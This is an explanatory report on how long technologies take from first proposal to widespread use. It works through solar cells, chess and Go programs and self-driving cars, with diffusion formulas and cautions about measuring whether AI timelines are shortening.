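# How long technologies take from early promise to practical use, and whether the time is getting shorter

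## How the time from promise to use is measured

New technologies usually take decades to go from a first working model to everyday use. Economists and historians of technology have long studied this delay. Energy researchers study it to judge whether a new low-carbon technology can cut emissions in time, and people who forecast artificial intelligence study it because the history of earlier machines is one of the few guides to how soon a system that works in a laboratory will matter outside it. Many forecasters add that the delay is shrinking, so past durations overstate the wait. Estimates of the delay, and of whether it is shrinking, depend on which events mark its start and end, and for some technologies that choice changes the measured delay by a century.

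### The case of the solar cell

In 1839 the French physicist Edmond Becquerel noticed that light produced small electric currents in metal electrodes in a solution. According to a US Department of Energy timeline, William Grylls Adams and Richard Evans Day found the effect in a solid, selenium, in 1876. In one test, described in John Perlin's *The Invention Of The Solar Cell*, they lit a candle an inch from a selenium bar and the needle of their meter jumped at once. A current caused by heat would have built up slowly, so light had to be the cause.

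Around 1883 the American inventor Charles Fritts made the first solar cells by coating a metal plate with selenium and gold leaf. He predicted that such plates would soon compete with Thomas Edison's new coal-fired power stations. They did not come close, turning less than one percent of sunlight into electricity, according to *April 25, 1954* (2009) by the American Physical Society (APS). In 1931 the German scientist Bruno Lange built a similar panel and made a similar prediction, but his panel was no more efficient.

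In February 1953 Daryl Chapin, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, began looking for a way to power telephone equipment in humid places where batteries failed early. His selenium solar cell converted a little less than 0.5 percent of the sunlight it received into electricity. A colleague, Gerald Pearson, then gave him a silicon cell that reached 2.3 percent. Within about a year Chapin, Pearson and the chemist Calvin Fuller had raised that to 6 percent, the level engineers of the time thought a serious power source needed. On 25 April 1954 Bell showed the press a panel of these cells powering a toy Ferris wheel.

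Products followed quickly, but large-scale use took decades. Western Electric began selling licences for solar cells in 1955, and early buyers put the cells into machines that changed dollar bills. Satellites carried them from 1958. Germany did not start its 1,000 Roofs programme until 1991. It paid 70% of the cost of panels on private homes and led to about 2,100 installations. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) dates the market entry of grid-connected solar power to that programme, and its widespread use in Germany to 2009.

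How long solar cells took depends on the start and end points. Widespread use came 170 years after Becquerel's work, 133 years after Adams and Day's, and 55 years after the Bell cell. The first sale came one year after the first practical cell.

### Four dates and three intervals

To avoid this problem, this report chooses four events in advance and dates the same four for every technology. This table gives the dates for solar cells. The report then does the same for chess and Go programs, self-driving cars, quantum computers, and machine translation, including the chatbots that grew out of it.

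| Date | The event | Solar cells |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | Someone proposes the technology for the task | About 1883 (Fritts) |
| First demonstration | A working system does the task in public, however poorly or narrowly | 1954 (Bell Laboratories) |
| Market introduction | Ordinary customers can buy or use it | 1991 (German homes) |
| Widespread use | The number in use first reaches 20% of its peak | 2009, or 2011 on newer figures |

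The time from promise to use can be divided into three intervals. Solar cells took 71 years to go from proposal to demonstration, 37 years from demonstration to market, and 18 to 20 years from market to widespread use. A single total would not show that the longest wait came before anyone had a cell good enough to run a machine.

Each of these entries required a judgement about how to define the task. Fritts's selenium plates produced a current, and the industrialist Werner von Siemens presented one to the Royal Academy of Prussia. The first demonstration therefore belongs in the 1880s if the task is "make electricity from light", but in 1954 if it is "run electrical equipment from light", because the selenium cells were too weak for that. The table uses the second wording. The same difficulty arises with any machine whose task has degrees. For example, people will disagree about whether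 a car that keeps to its lane on an empty road is driving. The only safeguard is to state the task before looking up the date.

The measured time also depends on which countries the dates come from. Gross and colleagues count an invention made anywhere in the world but take the later dates from one leading market, which for solar power is Germany. Solar power's market date would be earlier if they searched worldwide, because a one-megawatt solar power station was running in California in 1982, according to the Department of Energy's timeline.

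The date of widespread use can also change. While a technology is still growing, nobody knows its peak, so Gross and colleagues use the latest available figure instead. Germany had 39.3 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2015. The threshold for widespread use is a fifth of that, 7.9 GW, which the country passed in 2009. *Growth in renewable energy in 2025* (2026), from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, gives 117 GW for the end of 2025, which raises the threshold to 23.4 GW. Wissing (2012), in *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in Germany 2011*, lists 17.4 GW for 2010 and 24.8 GW for 2011, so the date of widespread use moves to 2011. If Germany reaches the government's 2030 target of 215 GW, the threshold becomes 43 GW and the date moves past 2015. The rule therefore gives durations that are too short for young technologies, which makes it look as if the time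 from promise to use is getting shorter.

### The S-shaped curve

The number of people using a successful technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off. Gross and colleagues describe two common explanations, either of which can account for the curve on its own. In the "epidemic" model, people hold back until they learn about the technology from existing users, so growth is fastest when there are many users to spread the information and many non-users left to hear it. In the "probit" model, firms adopt at different times because they have different aims and skills.

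The usual formula for this shape is the logistic function:

N(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here N(t) is the number in use in year t, L is the ceiling that number approaches, t₀ is the year it reaches half of L and grows fastest, and k is the steepness of the curve. Far below the ceiling, growth is almost exponential at rate k, so a k of 0.16 means roughly 17% more in use each year.

Researchers turn k into a number of years by asking how long the curve takes to climb from 10% to 90% of L. This is the diffusion time. At 10% of the ceiling the bottom of the fraction equals 10, so the exponential term equals 9, which happens ln(9)/k years before the midpoint. At 90% the exponential term equals 1/9, which happens ln(9)/k years after it. The gap is twice ln(9)/k:

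diffusion time = ln(81)/k ≈ 4.39/k

*Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) reports a median logistic growth rate, k, of 0.16 per year across a large collection of national records, covering technologies as different as appliances, power plants and digital products. At that rate, a technology takes about 27.5 years to grow from 10% to 90% of its eventual maximum.

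The measure doesn't account for how widely a technology is eventually adopted, so a gadget that climbs quickly to 2% of households and stops there has a shorter diffusion time than a telephone that takes forty years to reach everyone. It also works only for technologies whose growth followed an S-curve. Greene and colleagues began with 5,990 records, each for one technology in one country, and kept the 1,750 that the curve fitted closely and that gave a plausible k. This excluded most technologies that declined or grew in two separate waves.

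Estimating k from the early years and projecting it forward is also risky. By Wissing's figures, German solar capacity grew from 90 megawatts in 2000 to 24,820 in 2011, or about 67% a year, which corresponds to a k of roughly 0.51 and a diffusion time of 8.6 years. If the 2030 target of 215 gigawatts is taken as the ceiling, Germany passed 10% of it in 2011 and would have reached 90% by about 2020 at that k. Actual capacity at the end of 2025 was 54% of the target.

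### Three measures, three answers

Writers on this subject quote three different durations, often without saying which one they mean.

The formative phase is the early period of experiment and small markets before a technology begins mass growth. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, compared several ways to mark its start and end. It could start with the first significant prototype, the first commercial application, or the first sale that leads to a continuing series of products. It could end when the number of firms peaks, when costs fall fastest, when units reach a tenth of their eventual size, or when 2.5% of potential users have adopted the technology. They chose the continuing series for the start and the 2.5% mark for the end, mainly because these fitted the theory and data were available for nearly every technology. The choice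 of markers greatly affects the measured length. The car's formative phase in the United States lasted 23 years by the chosen markers, but 82 years with the earliest possible start and the latest possible end. For mobile phones, the figures are 14 and 55 years.

The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention anywhere in the world and its arrival in a given country. Economists use it to compare countries, but it doesn't measure how many people there went on to use the technology.

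The third measure is the diffusion time from the formula above.

German solar power shows how much these measures can differ. Its adoption lag was 37 years, from the Bell cell of 1954 to the 1,000 Roofs programme of 1991. By Bento and Wilson's markers, with 215 GW standing in for the full potential, its formative phase lasted 17 years, from 1991 until capacity passed 5.4 GW in 2008. Its diffusion time began in 2011 and has lasted at least 14 years so far. It will be about 18 years if Germany adds capacity at the pace its target requires. The three figures cover different stages, so the adoption lag of one technology is not comparable with the diffusion time of another.

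### What "timelines are shortening" can mean

An acceleration claim is a claim that newer technologies complete some stage of the path from promise to use in fewer years than older ones did. People who say that "timelines are shortening" may mean any of four things.

People who say the time is getting shorter may mean that research is faster, so that less time passes between a proposal and a working demonstration. But faster research doesn't necessarily bring widespread use much sooner. Chapin's work on the solar cell took about fourteen months. If better tools had cut that in half, the first practical solar cell would have come seven months sooner, but it would still have taken another 37 years to get from that cell to the German rooftops. Price had more to do with that wait than physics. According to the Department of Energy, solar cells cost $100 a watt until a redesign in the 1970s brought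 them down to $20.

People who say the time is getting shorter may mean that a first product appears sooner after the demonstration. Licences for solar cells were on sale within a year of the demonstration, but the Department of Energy describes the attempts to commercialise the cells in the 1950s and 1960s as faltering. A company can also bring a first product forward by selling something cruder. The time from demonstration to market then shrinks, but the time from market to widespread use may grow by the same amount, since customers wait for a version that works. Similarly, showing a prototype earlier shortens the time from promise to demonstration but may lengthen the time from demonstration to market.

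A third meaning is faster spread among users, which appears as a steeper curve. The statistical evidence for acceleration is strongest here, but it does not extend to the other stages. Greene and colleagues found that technologies which came to market more recently have spread faster. Bento and Wilson studied the formative phases of 16 technologies, from the steam engine to the compact fluorescent lamp, and found no clear trend towards shorter ones, though 16 cases are too few to rule a trend out. The two results are compatible, because a technology can spend as long as ever in small markets and then spread quickly once it leaves them. Technologies can also arrive sooner in developing economies without being used as intensively as in advanced ones. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) found that adoption lags have fallen steeply, while the intensity of use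 in developing economies remains at 53% of the level in advanced ones.

The fourth meaning concerns forecasts. Suppose a forecaster said in 2020 that some machine would arrive in 2050, and now says 2035. The forecaster may have excellent reasons for the change, such as a demonstration that came earlier than expected, but no technology has yet completed any stage in less time. Surveys that ask AI researchers for dates measure this kind of shortening. A revised forecast is not an acceleration claim in the sense above, though people often offer it as proof of one. Fritts and Lange both thought that solar power stations were close, and their confidence would have been a poor guide to the date. The same confusion can arise more trivially when a forecaster sticks to 2050 for ten years, because the remaining wait falls by ten years although the forecaster is no more optimistic.

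### Unfinished cases

Some technologies have not yet reached the end date, so only their minimum duration is known. Statisticians call these cases right-censored. LED lights are an example from a study by Gross and colleagues, which dates the invention of these lights to 1992 and their market introduction in Britain to 2002. By 2016 they made up 0.6% of the lights in British homes, and Gross and colleagues judged that they had not reached widespread use. The duration was therefore known only to be more than 24 years, but Gross and colleagues included it in their averages as 24. The median for all 13 technologies in the study was 32 years, but it would have been 39 if LED lights had taken 39 years or longer.

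Leaving out unfinished cases can make it look as if technologies are reaching widespread use faster when they are not. If, in every period, half of all technologies took 10 years to go from demonstration to widespread use and the other half took 40, every technology first demonstrated in 1950 would have finished by 2026, after an average of 25 years. Of those first demonstrated in 2010, only the faster half would have finished, after an average of 10 years. A chart of finished cases would show the average falling by more than half, although nothing had changed. The remedy is to include unfinished cases and record each as taking at least as long as it has taken so far. Self-driving cars and quantum computers, two of the technologies that AI forecasters cite most, both raise this problem.

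### The reference class

A forecaster estimates a typical duration from a set of past cases, called the reference class, and the choice of class can matter more than any later calculation. In the sample of Gross and colleagues, ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years from invention to widespread use, while consumer products and other devices that use energy took 27. A rooftop solar panel could belong to either group, since it generates electricity and a homeowner buys it. Counting from 1954, the first median predicts widespread use in 1997 and the second in 1981. The first prediction is too early by at least 12 years, even though its group includes solar power itself, and the second is too early by at least 28.

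Most reference classes are also biased towards success. Gross and colleagues deliberately chose technologies that had caught on, and Greene and colleagues acknowledge that public adoption data exist mainly for products that reached the market. A median drawn from such a class estimates how long a technology will take if it succeeds. It doesn't measure the chance of failure, so a forecaster who overlooks that condition will be too confident that the technology will arrive at all. For AI, choosing comparable cases is also difficult. A chatbot reaches its users over networks and devices they already own, which makes it look like a consumer product with a short wait, while a driverless taxi service needs vehicles, depots and permits in each city and looks more like the power station.

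## Chess and Go programs

Game programs have one of the longest and clearest records in artificial intelligence. Chess programs took about 40 years to go from a first complete game to beating the world champion, and Go programs took nearly 50. They took this long even though game programs need no factories or permits and anyone can see who won.

### Chess

In March 1949 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave a talk on how to make a computer play chess. Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had already built a machine in 1914 that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) set out a method for playing the whole game on a general-purpose computer. Shannon thought the problem "perhaps of no practical importance", but hoped that solving it would help with designing circuits, routing telephone calls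 and translating languages.

A chess player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to nearly a thousand positions, and a 40-move game can go about 10^120 ways. A machine that checked one of these every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon proposed that the machine look only a few moves ahead and score the positions it reaches. In his example each side gets a total, and the score is White's total minus Black's:

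total = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M

K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of the side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are the numbers of its doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves it has. The machine assumes that its opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the machine. If White has three possible moves, and the worst replies to them score +1, −7 and −6, White plays the first. This rule is called minimax. Looking further ahead avoids more blunders, but each extra pair of moves multiplies the work by almost a thousand, so a program's strength depended heavily on the computer's speed.

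Around 1957 Alex Bernstein and his colleagues at IBM finished the first program that could play complete games of chess. A program at Los Alamos had played a simplified game the year before, on a six-by-six board without bishops. Bernstein's program saved time by examining only the most promising moves. According to History of Information's *Alex Bernstein & Colleagues Program an IBM 704 Computer*, it took about eight minutes per move and could beat an inexperienced player. *The history of computer chess part 4 Alex Bernstein continued* (2019) quotes Bernstein's view that it played "a sort of respectable beginner's game". The Computer History Museum's *Alex Bernstein plays computer chess on the IBM 704* (1958) is the surviving part of an educational film that showed the program to the public.

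Ten years later MacHack IV became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four. The chess master David Levy saw no point in playing a formal match against any program until 1977. In 1988 Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Part of its team moved to IBM and built Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match.

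*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the strength of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. It measured strength by Elo rating, on which a beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1,500 and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human in history, 2,882. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more points, and differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength.

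The 88% probably overstates hardware's contribution. Computers and software improved over the same years, so a comparison across time can't easily separate their effects. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers' experiments show that more computing power improves results. This is true, but it doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from computing power. They also cite a test suggesting that modern chess software would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994.

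Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, saw the same effect while preparing for a match planned for 2001. In a memoir on the site of Chess Tigers, a German chess organisation, he recalls going through the Deep Blue games on his laptop with Fritz, a commercial program, and being shocked that Fritz played better than Deep Blue. Only two years earlier, Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, had suggested that a laptop might beat the champion if it had a new, faster chess chip, but Fritz needed no special chip.

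### Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. After one move each there are about 130,000 possible positions, compared with 400 in chess. Scoring a position is also harder than in chess, because all stones are alike and each stone's value depends on the stones around it. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a reasonable game of Go would be harder to program than a reasonable game of chess. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 as part of his doctoral work.

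Go programs stayed weak for decades. Go players even out a game by giving the weaker side extra stones at the start. In 1994 the program that won the computer world championship received 15 extra stones against young players and lost all three games. In 1998 very strong players could give programs 25 or more extra stones and still win. Faster computers made almost no difference to these programs, which relied on hand-written rules about good play.

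In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many quick random games from it to the end and counting the wins, instead of using a scoring formula. The program then spends more time on the moves that did well. By 2009 Go programs using this method could hold the rank of an advanced amateur. One beat a professional in 2010 with seven extra stones, and others won with four in 2012 and 2013.

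AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, combined tree search with neural networks, which learn from examples rather than follow hand-written rules. One network learned which moves were worth considering and another learned to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first, in May 2017. Later that year DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke.

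Hardware mattered in Go too. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, although they had to guess how many of Deep Blue's processors equal one modern chip. But differences in computing power explain only 49% of the variation in strength among Go programs since 1990. That fits the history of these programs, which improved most when new methods arrived in 2006 and 2015.

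### From beginner to champion

Forecasters care about these histories partly because they want to know whether a machine that reaches ordinary human ability will pass the best humans within months or take decades. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, pointed out that chess programs had spent about four decades beating steadily better players. In 2020 AI Impacts, the research group Grace writes for, dated when machines went from ordinary human ability to beating the best humans in several tasks.

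| Task | Beginner level | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts (checkers) | About 1956, or 1961 at the latest | 1994: level with the world champion | About 38, at least 33 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006: rating above any human's | About 49 |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017: beat the top-ranked player | More than 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | 1998 | 2018: beat a strong professional | About 21 |
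| ImageNet (sorting photographs) | 2012 | 2015: beat a trained human | 3 |

The evidence for several of the start dates is weak. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) relies on a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who put a machine at about 800 points in 1957 but gave no source. A second chart, from the magazine Dr. Dobb's, puts a machine above 1,000 points around 1950, before any computer had played a full game. Moravec's figure is more believable because it agrees with what Bernstein said about his program. For the end date, AI Impacts chose 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 points, against 2,851 for Kasparov. It didn't use Deep Blue's win because one match doesn't prove a higher rating. Counting from 1957 to that match gives 40 years.

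The start date for Go is even less certain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki, which suggest that programs were better than beginners by 1987. The British Go Association's *Computers and Go* also places the first beginner-level programs on PCs in the 1980s. Nobody seems to know how well Zobrist's program played, but if it was already as good as a beginner in 1968, Go programs took 49 years to cross the human performance range, the same as chess programs.

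AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts with a program that Arthur Samuel showed on television in February 1956, and warns that its data are somewhat unreliable. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew because he had cancer, so Chinook became champion without having shown that it was better than him.

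The StarCraft figure measures a different interval, from the year the game came out to DeepMind's victory over Grzegorz Komincz, who placed about 13th in that year's professional circuit. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) based the start date on private conversations with people who write programs for the game. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) largely agreed with critics who said that DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than a person. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) reported that a later version could beat 99.8% of human players, so it was very good but not superhuman.

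Programs took only about three years to go from beginner level to beating a trained human on ImageNet, but the comparison with chess is uneven. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and a program gets five guesses at what each one shows. Five people tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median error rate was 19%. A program called AlexNet beat that in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. The better of two people who had trained for the task had an error rate of 5.1%, and a program reached 4.5% in 2015. Hardly anyone practises sorting photographs, so "trained human" here means the better of two volunteers, whereas in chess it means the best of millions of players. Programs had also been classifying images for at least 14 years before they reached beginner level.

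Another analysis of ImageNet, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, shows how loose these categories are. It treats the 5.1% error rate as average human performance and dates superhuman performance to 2017. It also counts the first ImageNet contest in 2010 as the first attempt, so the time from first attempt to beginner level is 3 years instead of more than 14.

### Whether the crossings are getting shorter

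Most of the strong acceleration that the table seems to show disappears when the end point is the same each time. If the machine has to draw level with the champion or beat them in a match, draughts took about 38 years, chess 40 and Go between 30 and 49. This measure excludes StarCraft and ImageNet, because no champion took part.

Programs also crossed the range of human skill quickly in some earlier games. Grace's 2015 article puts the time for backgammon at about two decades, and a backgammon program was already playing close to the level of the best humans in the early 1990s. For limit hold'em, a simple form of poker with fixed bets, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years from better than average play in 1997 to unbeatable play in 2015. Programs did not beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, the most widely played form of poker, until 2019.

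Work on later games also started with advantages that earlier work lacked. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power used in chess grew by about 38% a year. At that rate, a programmer in 1998, when StarCraft came out, had several hundred thousand times as much as Bernstein. DeepMind had also trained neural networks to play Go before it took on StarCraft. These advantages are reasons why a later task can go faster, but they also mean that much of the work was done before the start date. Counting every game from 1957 reverses the trend, with 40 years for chess, 60 for Go and 61 for StarCraft. Neither way of counting is much evidence for or against acceleration, because in each case the choice of start date produces most of the trend.

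The choice of tasks adds a further bias. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* (2022) lists four games and one medical task, the diagnosis of an eye disease. Researchers like games because progress is easy to measure. The list also leaves out unfinished cases, so it can include recently begun tasks only if machines completed them quickly.

Yearly rates of improvement give a somewhat better comparison. Go programs gained an average of 84 Elo points a year and chess programs 37.6, but a tenfold increase in computing power came with almost the same gain in both games, 246 points in Go and 242 in chess. The computing power used for Go doubled every year, which by itself would add about 74 points a year, while the slower growth in computing power for chess would add about 34. The Go ratings are rough because Thompson and colleagues had to convert them from amateur ranks. Still, Go programs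 seem to have improved faster mainly because their developers increased computing power faster, which only a developer with a growing budget can keep doing.

### Forecasts

In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. They also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. Their reasons, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), were that programs had already proved theorems, played fair checkers and learned the rudiments of chess, and that research was moving quickly.

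The chess forecast was 30 years too early. Hardware speed explains much of the error. At the rates that Thompson and colleagues measured, computing power grows about 25-fold in ten years, which adds about 340 Elo points. That would have raised a program from 800 points to about 1,140, still well below an average player. Simon had no such figures in 1957, when programs had only just begun to play. In an email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again.

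With Go, by contrast, forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at the game, but it took 19. In 2016 the technology site HEXUS reported that, until recently, people had expected a serious challenge to professionals to be at least ten years away. A StarCraft researcher writing in Game Developer had likewise expected DeepMind to need several years to reach professional level in that game after taking it up in 2016, but it needed about two.

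Grace wrote in January 2015 that Go programs were not yet superhuman "but getting close". Results from handicap games also suggested this. Between 2010 and 2013, the number of extra stones a program needed against a professional fell from seven to four, or about one a year. If that trend had continued in a straight line, the number would have reached zero in 2016 or 2017. A few games against different opponents are weak evidence, and the last stones of handicap could have been the hardest to eliminate. But extending the trend would have given a better forecast than reasoning from how difficult Go seemed.

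### What counts as practical use

People bought chess programs long before the programs played well. In 1976 Peter Jennings wrote Microchess for a hobby computer and sold it as a printed listing that customers typed in. According to the Computer History Museum's *Early Microcomputer Chess*, later versions sold several million copies, and the company that bought the program used some of the profits to market VisiCalc, one of the first spreadsheets.

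The first ready-made chess computer, the Fidelity Chess Challenger, went on sale in 1977. It could play only Black and looked just one move ahead. Chess Computer UK's *Fidelity Chess Challenger (CC1)* explains that the machine also swapped the board's letters and numbers, so the common opening move e2–e4 appeared as 5b–5d. The Computer History Museum's *Computer Chess Boards* says it played below amateur level but was an instant success. Customers wanted an opponent who was always available, even a weak one.

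Go followed a similar path. Bruce Wilcox's program Nemesis won a computer tournament in 1984 and later became a commercial product, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. A boxed Macintosh version, Wilcox's *Nemesis go master* (1990), came with a starter kit for beginners. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but it published the method, which other programmers used to build strong programs, including the free Leela Zero.

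By 2026 the best chess programs had been stronger than every human for about 20 years, and a phone could beat the world champion. Researchers went further with draughts, proving in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Go programs are also far stronger than people, but not in every position. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by using a weakness that another program had found. Some interest has since moved to general-purpose systems. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for large language models, which learn mainly from text and were not designed for chess.

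Shannon cared more about applying the methods to other problems, which took much longer. One clear case is AlphaDev, which DeepMind described in June 2023. It adapted AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also taught itself chess, to sorting short lists of numbers. DeepMind treated the task as a game in which each move adds one instruction to a computer program, and the score depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it runs. AlphaDev found faster routines than human programmers had written, and they were already part of a standard library for the programming language C++ when DeepMind announced them. The announcement came 74 years after Shannon's talk, but only seven years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

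### The four dates

In this table the task is to play a complete game, however badly.

| Date | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 1949 (Shannon's talk) | 1965 at the latest (Good) |
| First demonstration | 1958 (Bernstein's program on film) | 1968–1970 (Zobrist's program and thesis) |
| Market introduction | 1977 (Chess Challenger), or 1976 for hobbyists | Between 1984 and 1990 (Nemesis) |
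| Widespread use | Unknown | Unknown |

Chess and Go programs have very probably both passed the threshold for widespread use, but finding out when would require yearly counts of users, which sales of single products such as Microchess don't provide. Chess programs took 19 years to get from demonstration to market. Go programs, which came later, took between 14 and 22 years, so there is no sign that the time got shorter.

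If the task is the stricter one of beating the best human players, the first demonstrations came in 1997 for chess and 2016 for Go, roughly half a century after the first proposals. The wait for a product is then very short, because by about 2001 Kramnik could run a program better than Deep Blue on his laptop.

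## Self-driving cars

A computer drove a van along an empty German motorway in 1987, but the public could not hail a car with no one in the driver's seat until 2020. People who doubt that AI will spread quickly often point to this gap. A self-driving car's mistakes can kill people, unlike a chess program's. By late 2026 a few thousand of these cars were carrying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, but they accounted for a tiny share of all driving.

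### From radio control to the motorway

On 27 July 1925 a car with nobody at the wheel drove up Broadway and down Fifth Avenue in New York. The Houdina Radio Control Company had fitted it with an antenna and small electric motors that worked the controls, and an operator in a car behind steered it by radio. It reportedly just missed several trucks and a milk wagon before it crashed into a sedan. A person was still driving the car, but the company had shown the public what a driverless car would look like.

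In the 1950s General Motors and the electronics company RCA tested cars that followed electric cables under the road. These cars could keep to a lane, but only on roads with the cable installed. In 1977 engineers at Japan's Tsukuba Mechanical Engineering Laboratory built a car that used cameras to follow white markings, at up to about 30 km/h.

Computers in the 1970s were far too slow to guide a vehicle through an unmarked scene. In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, Brooks (2023) recalls helping Hans Moravec test a wheeled robot, the Stanford Cart, in the summer of 1979. They worked after midnight, when few others were using the laboratory's mainframe. The robot took nine pictures with a sliding camera, spent about fifteen minutes planning a path around the obstacles, and then drove one metre without using its camera. Its average speed was four metres an hour.

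Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, achieved much more with similar hardware. His programs examined only the parts of each image that mattered, such as the edges of the lane, and predicted where those would appear in the next image. In 1987 his van reached 96 km/h on a stretch of motorway with no other traffic. It controlled its own steering, accelerator and brakes, but it could not deal with other cars.

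By the mid-1990s Dickmanns's cars could drive themselves in motorway traffic. In 1994 two of them drove more than 1,000 km in ordinary traffic on motorways near Paris. In 1995 one drove from Munich to Denmark and back, at times faster than 175 km/h, and the person on board had to take over about every 9 km on average. The same year a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a 2,800-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while its two passengers worked the pedals. None of these cars could have handled city streets, with their junctions, cyclists and double-parked vans.

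### The DARPA races and Google's project

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest over a 150-mile route through the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best covered 7.3 miles. A year later five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won $2 million. The desert had no oncoming traffic, so the vehicles only had to stay on the track and avoid obstacles. For the 2007 race DARPA built a mock town on a disused air base, where vehicles had to park, give way at junctions and merge with human-driven cars. The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and six teams finished it.

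Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. In under two years, the team met an early goal of driving ten 100-mile routes on California roads without the engineer at the wheel having to step in. In 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel or pedals. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016.

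Waymo began charging for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018. Only people from an earlier trial could join at first, and an employee usually sat behind the wheel. In October 2020 the company opened its service to the public without anyone in the driver's seat, in an area of about 50 square miles.

### How long it took

The time to the 2020 service depends on which of these vehicles counts as the start.

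| Start | What the vehicle could do | Years to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | Follow radio commands from a human driver | 95 |
| 1987 | Drive itself on an empty motorway | 33 |
| 1995 | Drive itself on busy motorways, with frequent human help | 25 |
| 2007 | Drive itself through a mock town with some traffic | 13 |

A forecaster should count from the date when self-driving cars were about as developed as the technology being forecast. In 1925 nobody knew how to build one, so the 95-year wait from that date is the right comparison for a machine that exists only as an idea. It is still a weak comparison, because for the first twenty years there were no electronic computers to put in the car.

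The 33 years from 1987 are a more useful guide for a technology whose central method has just worked in easy conditions. Progress was slow for part of that time, because the European programme that funded Dickmanns's cars ended in 1995 and the DARPA races did not begin until 2004. A forecaster who expects steady funding might therefore subtract several years.

The 13 years from 2007 are a suitable estimate for a machine that can already do most of the task in a trial and has a rich company backing it. But that stage is hard to recognise at the time. In 1995 a car steered itself for 98% of the way across America, and it must also have looked nearly finished. A forecaster who added 13 years to that date would have expected driverless taxis in 2008.

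### Why the last stage was slow

Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer-vision team for Tesla's self-driving software until 2022, calls the work of making such software reliable a "march of nines". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine, to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the first. He estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years.

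A car that already drives well may still need many more nines of reliability. Dickmanns's car needed help about every 9 km, or 5.6 miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets where its cars operate are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. That is 47,000 times as far, or almost five more nines. At Karpathy's pace of roughly two years each, they would take about nine years, close to the eleven that Google and Waymo needed after 2009.

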